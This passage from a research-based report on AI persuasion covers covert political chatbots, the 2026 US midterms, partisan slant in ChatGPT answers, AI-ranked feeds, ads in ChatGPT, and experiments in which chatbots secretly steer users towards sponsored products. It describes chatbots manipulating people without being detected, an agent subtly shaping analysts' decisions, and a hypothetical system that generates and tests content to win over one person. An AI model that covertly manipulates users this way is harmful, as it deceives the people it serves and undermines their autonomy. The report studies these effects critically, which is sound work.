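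If a covert chatbot is persuasive but its subject rarely comes up, it could be dangerous when used on subjects people raise every day, such as their health or money. If it persuades poorly even when its subject comes up, it would be less of a worry on any subject.

Secrecy itself probably didn't weaken the argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, so concealing that intent should, if anything, help. A secret aim was effective in Sabour and colleagues' shopping experiment, but every conversation in it was about the purchase. A covert political chatbot has to fit its case into an answer about something else, so it may have room for only a sentence or two, while one that argues openly has several minutes and can make dozens of claims.

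The open conversation's effect also had less time to fade, because the conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use. If the effect faded to about 40 per cent of its original size in a month, as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, it would be 0.14 SD, still about four times the covert chatbot's effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. His experiment is the best evidence so far on political arguments slipped into everyday use, because it measured both this covert approach and the usual experimental one. But it covered only one economic policy and one chatbot, and it did not measure emotional dependence.

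That last limit doesn't apply to a warm or flattering manner, which can be present in every reply, whether the user asks about a quarrel or a recipe. Many people also seek it out. The Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of US adults, and nearly 40 per cent of those under 50, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. A small effect on political views is therefore poor evidence about attachment or loneliness.

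Covert field experiments are rare partly because they are hard to justify ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics AI agents used in an earlier experiment, which University of Zurich researchers ran on the Reddit forum Change My View without telling its users and discontinued after a backlash. Even in that experiment, the agents were addressing people who had asked for a debate, since users post on the forum to invite arguments against their opinions.

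### The same effects across a population

We can turn Kalla's figures into population averages by assuming how many people each kind of persuasion reaches. We assume that 2 per cent of a population has the open conversation, or that half uses the covert chatbot for eight weeks. For a feed, the nearest comparable figure is the 0.12 SD shift that Gauthier and colleagues found when people moved from X's chronological feed to its ranked one. We assume that 15 per cent of the population makes that move.

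| Source of influence | Share of population reached | Effect on those reached | Average shift in population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 2% | 0.36 SD | 0.0072 SD |
| Covert chatbot for eight weeks | 50% | 0.034 SD | 0.017 SD |
| Ranked feed for seven weeks | 15% | 0.12 SD | 0.018 SD |

The weaker chatbot has more than twice the total effect of the stronger one because it reaches 25 times as many people. But this order depends on the share of the population each is assumed to reach. If 5 per cent had the open conversation, its average effect across the population would be 0.018 SD, slightly more than the covert chatbot's.

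The two chatbot rows are also based on the assumption that a chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction. Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. If both groups were the same size and moved equally, the population average would not change, and opinions would move closer together. A propagandist would want to move everyone the same way, but people who already agree with him can't move as far in that direction.

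The feed row is even less comparable. It uses an index of views on many political questions, while Kalla measured views on one policy, and it applies only to people who are new to the ranked feed. The totals for the feed and the covert chatbot are similar because of the assumptions, so they don't show that the two are equally powerful.

All three totals are small, but in a large electorate they can represent many people. If the covert chatbot changed support for the policy by 1 percentage point among half the electorate, overall support would change by half a point, or 500,000 people in an electorate of 100 million. Many people wouldn't change their vote because their opinion on one policy changed.

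*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, quotes David Rand of Cornell University on experiments that asked people about their votes before recent elections. After talking to a chatbot that argued for a candidate, about one person in 25 in the US and one in 10 in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, though Rand warned that stated intentions aren't votes. If 2 per cent of the American electorate had such a conversation, about 0.08 per cent of voters would change their stated choice. About a third of the persuasive effect remained in the US after a month, so a conversation in early October would have much less effect by polling day.

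### The price of attention

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention or changing a view they already hold. He expects these two difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether someone uses it to promote a conspiracy theory or to help people stop smoking.

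Simon supports his argument with an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues. They put the cost of persuading one voter, including the expense of reaching people, at $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a persuasive message, which is now close to nothing.

The estimate appears alongside experiments on attitudes to immigration. In the first, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher gave a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy. Others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which either posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the policy immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. Newer models are more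 persuasive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should lower the cost per persuaded voter. Cheaper computing would lower it much less if most of the money goes on finding people willing to talk.

Unlike an outside campaign, a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach people, because they already use its product. Adding a sentence meant to persuade them would cost it almost nothing. Kalla's result suggests that the sentence would usually achieve little, because users would see it but few would be persuaded. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore a better guide to what an outside campaign can do than to what the owner of a chatbot or a feed could do.

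### The American elections of November 2026

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns could not turn AI's persuasiveness into votes in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. His evidence covers advertisements, text messages, polls and foreign influence operations.

According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, most of it by Republicans. One ad showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, as did Democrats across the country.

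This shows that AI ads didn't rescue the Republicans. It doesn't show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows how the party would have done without them. It is also weak evidence about conversation with AI, because an AI-generated video is a fixed message that can't respond to a viewer who finds it ridiculous. Researchers and strategists told reporters that many of the ads showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have made the ads look manipulative.

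AI text messages are closer to the laboratory experiments, since voters could reply and get an answer. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 12 per thousand messages. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 0.36 SD, the average shift among targeted voters would have been 0.006 SD.

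People who answer a campaign's texts are also probably not typical voters. They may already support the candidate, or enjoy arguing with campaigns. But the messages may still be useful to a campaign if they change few minds, because Vector's chatbots also record what voters care about, which helps the campaign decide what to say elsewhere.

Tadepalli considers the polls his most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, he argues, the party that bought most of them should have beaten its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a reasonable argument against a large late swing, but polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error would easily hide a half-point AI effect. The comparison also misses any change before the last polls, because their figures would already include it.

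Foreign influence operations seem to have failed mostly because they lacked an audience. CNA reports that Graphika, a social network analysis firm, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from their own circles. Tadepalli describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's first report on such operations. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

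Successful operations may be harder to find than failed ones. An operation that posts obvious slogans from new accounts is easy to catch, but Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that people targeted have a reason to keep quiet. The public record probably makes these operations look less competent than they are, though it would have to be badly incomplete to hide mass persuasion.

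### What ChatGPT told voters

Tadepalli's evidence concerns messages that campaigns and governments sent to voters. Voters also asked chatbots their own questions, without any campaign having to pay for their attention. Between 31 October and 3 November, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask a set of election questions through their own accounts. Each person asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

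With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. This SD is based on the spread of the answers, so the figure can't be compared with Kalla's 0.034, which is about people's attitudes. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, while their sources and tone barely changed. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

A week after the election, the team repeated the audit with 167 users and put the questions in the past tense. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that in 34 of 616 answers, ChatGPT now named a candidate, usually a Democrat, as a better match for the user's priorities. Before the election, 78 per cent of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI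 had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards, none did. The timing suggests that OpenAI had made special arrangements for the election, and that ChatGPT's restraint may have depended on them.

These audits measured the slant of answers, and nobody knows whether that slant changed any votes. An answer tilted towards the user's own party is more likely to reassure her than to convert her. Across the country, the effects of such answers on the vote count would largely cancel out. They could still push supporters of the two parties further apart, which would not show up in an election result.

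Campaigns have also started trying to influence what chatbots tell people. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race chatbots did not recognise. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that the race would be listed there. This helped voters, but a campaign could use the same method to spread a flattering account of its own candidate. Voters who asked a chatbot about the race would then get that account as their answer, with no sign that it came from a campaign.

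### Why small effects could still matter

People who worry about AI persuasion can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that it covers too short a period. Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but people may use chatbots for decades. If each eight weeks of covert argument added another 0.034 SD, a year would add 0.22 SD. If the effect faded to 40 per cent of its size each month, only 16 per cent would survive the next eight weeks, and the total would level off at about 0.04 SD. Kalla's experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes, so it can't show whether covert argument would be a serious political force or a negligible one.

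If a billion people use chatbots each week, even a shift of 1 percentage point is ten million people. The number is alarming only if the shifts go in the same direction, and the strongest reason to expect this is that so many people use the same few models. A model's slight leaning affects every conversation on the subject, while the different opinions and mistakes of many human canvassers partly cancel out.

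An experiment by Anthropic shows how such a leaning could affect professional work. According to Obozrevatel's Russian-language account, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, 50 analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advice programme for farmers at a fictional cooperative. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each analyst, a coin toss decided which options the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue its case well without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence pointed to the other option.

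The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected from the coin toss if the agent had no influence. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent opposed a view they already held, and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Most analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent openly acknowledged it. Just over half regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

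The influence on the final decision was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme to every farm, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent opposed it. Anthropic had strengthened the agents' leanings to measure them, so the effect in everyday work may be smaller. But the agent was helping with the decision it influenced, whereas in Kalla's experiment the topic had to come up by chance. The researchers worry that many teams could use models with the same preferences. The teams' conclusions would then agree, and a reader might mistake this for independent confirmation.

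AI can influence ordinary users in a similar way. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with help from an AI that researchers had set to favour one side. Participants' views moved towards the AI's, and warning them about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect. Chatbots may also influence opinions when the subject is not controversial. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that using them to learn about history influenced people's opinions, and quotes a researcher's concern that the companies behind the models could shape what people think.

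*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum discussion, considers a future in which AI systems influence a person and also her allies and social media, so that everyone she might consult has heard the same case. None of the experiments tests this. Their participants went back to friends, newspapers and feeds that the chatbot had not influenced, which may be one reason the effects faded. The scenario would remove those independent sources, but it requires far more control over people's surroundings than any campaign in 2026 had.

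Slow or small effects would also be very hard to detect. The population average for the covert chatbot, 0.017 SD, is about as small as the benefit of personalisation in the 2025 experiments, so a simple experiment would again need more than 50,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. Researchers can't measure such effects from an election, because everyone votes in the same political climate and there is no comparison group without chatbots. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the experiment by giving random groups different versions of its model and surveying them. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation, or a great deal of money and several years.

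## Systems that combine ranking and generation

Companies now combine recommender systems and generative AI in several ways. X ranks posts with a model adapted from a language model. Meta uses what people tell its chatbot to choose which posts and ads they see, and also runs a feed in which every video is AI-generated. OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT.

### Language models that rank posts

X's main feed uses a "Grok-based" model, according to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code. Grok is better known as a chatbot, but the ranking model doesn't generate text. X's engineers took the code for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, from an older open model called Grok-1. Their version takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares instead of text, and estimates the probability of 15 reactions to each post instead of predicting the next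 word. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, like the one for Dana's feed earlier, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. A separate service classifies posts by topic and looks for spam.

This may predict reactions better, but the model can still only choose among existing posts and ads. Using it also makes the ranking harder to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions of the code showed preferences for Elon Musk's posts. A preference that a model has learned from data wouldn't appear as a line of code. PPC Land reported that X announced the new system's code in January 2026. The experiments by Gauthier and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024, so their results may not hold for the current ranking.

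Other companies give language models a larger role. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, distinguish systems in which a language model produces the recommendations from those in which it helps a conventional recommender, for example by reading product descriptions. They list ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon among the companies with live systems. Meta uses a language model to match ads to people on Facebook. AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs* reports that this raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by nearly 2 per cent in the audiences targeted, or about 20 more for every 1,000.

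### Conversations that shape the feed

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts, videos and ads in most regions. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the data includes people's prompts, the AI's responses, any feedback on them, and what other people tell the AI about a user.

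The ranking software can therefore use preferences that people state, such as Dana's worry about early deliveries, as well as the ones it infers. Meta describes the conversations as one more signal for its recommendations, so the ranking presumably still optimizes for the same reactions as before. Users can adjust their ad preferences and feed controls, but someone who sees an ad for boots may not connect it with last week's chat.

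Meta says it doesn't use conversations about politics, health, religion and several other sensitive subjects to show people ads. This promise covers only ads, so Dana's opinion of the road charge might still affect which posts she sees. No public experiment appears to have tested whether feeds informed by conversations change beliefs or feelings more than ordinary feeds do.

Meta has different rules for Muse, an assistant it launched in September 2026 that can book travel and make purchases. The company says it keeps Muse conversations separate from its ad systems, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Muse Wants to Own the Moment Before the Purchase*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the assistant as one that proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas, so it may raise a subject without being asked, as a feed does.

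### Feeds of generated video

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in September 2025 and began testing it as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico in February 2026. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) explains that users generate a video from scratch or remix one from the feed, then edit it and add music. They can post the result on Vibes or share it on Instagram and Facebook. OpenAI's Sora app also combined video generation with a social feed until the company closed it on 26 April 2026.

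A person still decides to make each video on Vibes, and other people see it afterwards. Vibes doesn't generate a new video for each viewer in response to what she has just watched. The model does make production cheaper, which could fill the feed with more versions of whatever gets attention. Kumari doesn't say what the ranking maximises, but if it works like the ranking in Meta's other feeds, it relies on predicted reactions. Viewers know the videos on Vibes are artificial because the feed contains nothing else, but they may not know this when they see one on Instagram.

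Almost nothing is known about how such a feed affects beliefs and emotions. The feed experiments described earlier changed which posts people saw, and none compared a feed of AI-generated videos with a feed of videos made by people.

### Advertising beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, it had extended them to 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the ads below ChatGPT's answers.

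According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system picks ads based on the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats, ChatGPT's memory and earlier reactions to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation and runs the auction among advertisers.

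When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the ad most relevant to the chat would be shown first. The later description adds advertisers' bids and "expected relevance and outcomes" to the criteria. Advertisers can now pay for views or clicks, or have the system optimise for conversions. In this part of ChatGPT, OpenAI therefore has much the same incentive as a company running an advertising feed, although OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent.

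OpenAI also says that the ads come from a separate system and do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Each ad is labelled, and users can ask why they are seeing it, turn off personalisation or choose a free version with no ads but fewer features. The company doesn't accept political ads or place ads near conversations about politics or health. A campaign for the road charge therefore couldn't place an ad below Dana's question about it, but she might see an ad from a company that sells delivery vans when she asks about running a bakery.

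The separation matters because a seller might prefer to influence the answer itself. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. A sponsored agent could answer a customer's objections, which an ordinary ad can't do. Meta says Muse has no ads, but Mark Zuckerberg has suggested charging merchants a small fee when Muse helps someone buy something, Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* reports. Such a fee would give Meta a reason to want Muse's users to buy something, even if no merchant could pay for a recommendation.

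### Steering inside the answer

The best evidence on what happens without that separation comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. They secretly and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five recent language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

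Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
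| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Conversation alone made little difference. The large increase came when the model had instructions to persuade, and the model seems to have persuaded people partly by neglecting the other books. In the openly promotional version, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book, and added caveats to the others far more often. It rarely made things up. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the others, but the researchers did not randomise these tactics, so the hedging may not have caused the choice.

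Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are far from sufficient. They estimate that the labels produced a reduction of 5.7 percentage points, but their standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. They also tested the labelled version some weeks after the unlabelled one, on new participants. The labels may therefore have helped somewhat, though even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot far more effective than the search page. The low detection score with labels is harder to interpret, because some people may have seen the labels without taking them as a sign of bias.

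The participants also had little at stake. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, more than 60 per cent in every group took the dollar. Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuaded participants were genuinely convinced, because they kept their books about as often as the others did. But they would also have done so if most people didn't much mind which book they got. Steering someone among five similar novels is probably easier than changing her mind about a road charge. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up the books online.

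Earlier experiments also support this conclusion. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 asked about people's preferences and significantly shifted their choices towards one product. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested targeted ads in a chatbot's answers to 179 people. Even with a disclosure, 49 per cent noticed no ads. People who got no disclosure found the answers with ads more credible and helpful than ordinary answers, while those who got one found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

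*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment in which users could spend their own money, randomly varied the tone of a US company's travel-planning chatbot for 282 people. Those given an enthusiastic chatbot wrote longer prompts. Both the enthusiastic and expressionless chatbots led to more subscription purchases than a chatbot with no instructions about tone. The groups were small, and because opposite tones both raised sales, the results don't show that enthusiasm in particular increases them.

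Some methods of steering have so far been tested only on machines. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping agent selected the sponsored product in 40 per cent of 40 cases after asking a neutral question and in 70 per cent after asking a one-sided one. *AdSteer* (2026) blends ads into answers, but only language models judged how natural and trustworthy the results were. One defence has also been tested only on machines. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but users who do not suspect steering have no reason to make that request.

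### A feed that writes and replies

The greater fear is a single system that combines a feed's reach and behavioural data with a language model's ability to write and reply. Suppose such a system had the goal of getting Dana to support the road charge. It would have data on which videos she finishes and when she is most likely to respond. It could generate several short clips about the charge, test them on people with similar habits, and show her the most successful one without her asking about the subject. If she objected in a comment, it could answer her, then use her reaction to improve its next attempt.

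If the feed and the chatbot were combined, the system would not be limited to what other people had posted, and it could raise the subject before Dana did. Users' reactions would also serve as a reward for what the system wrote, not just for what it selected.

Parts of this loop already exist. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained to write ad text that draws more clicks. Meta compared it with an earlier model in a randomised trial among real advertisers. The trial measured clicks on fixed ads and did not test whether the text changed beliefs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* describes an image generator that draws on Instagram for social context. But none of the companies describes a product that runs the whole loop, and no public experiment appears to have tested one on people.

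We can estimate what the combination might add from the campaign that texted the whole city an invitation to chat, which gave an average shift of 0.3 points. If a feed showed the invitation to 90 per cent of the city instead of 60, and its data helped it draw 10 per cent of those people into a conversation instead of 5, the same 10-point effect per conversation would give an average shift of 0.9 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.9 points, three times as much. If the data also made the conversation 5 per cent more persuasive, the average would rise only to 0.945. The percentages for the feed are invented, but they illustrate how behavioural data could matter much more for getting people's attention than for tailoring the argument.

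### Reasons for doubt

The 5 per cent gain in persuasiveness comes from the large 2025 experiments on personalisation. Research on advertising also suggests a small effect. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred AI-written ads matched to their personality about as often as human-written ones (51.1 against 48.9 per cent). AI ads based on general principles of persuasion did better, at 59.1 per cent. However, the models in these studies had only a few facts or traits to work with, not years of someone's clicks. Meta's gain of nearly 2 per cent does draw on such records, but it was measured against a system that already personalised its ads, so the total effect of personalisation could be much larger.

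People can also leave. Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January its downloads had fallen by 45 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). This means fewer new users but doesn't show how many existing ones stopped watching, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for closing the app. Still, an unlimited supply of generated video evidently wasn't enough to keep the app growing.

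People find it harder to leave an app that their friends use or that stores years of their conversations, and advertising alone may not drive many users away. Across four experiments, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that free users preferred full features with ads. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, but these are the company's own figures and cover labelled ads shown outside the answer.

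A company that secretly sold its chatbot's recommendations would risk more than one that did the same with search results. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping the book they had chosen fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books, and barely changed in the search group. But users can only react to steering they find out about. Before learning of the sponsorship, 78 per cent of the people whose chatbot openly promoted the sponsored books, but didn't label them as sponsored, had reported no bias.
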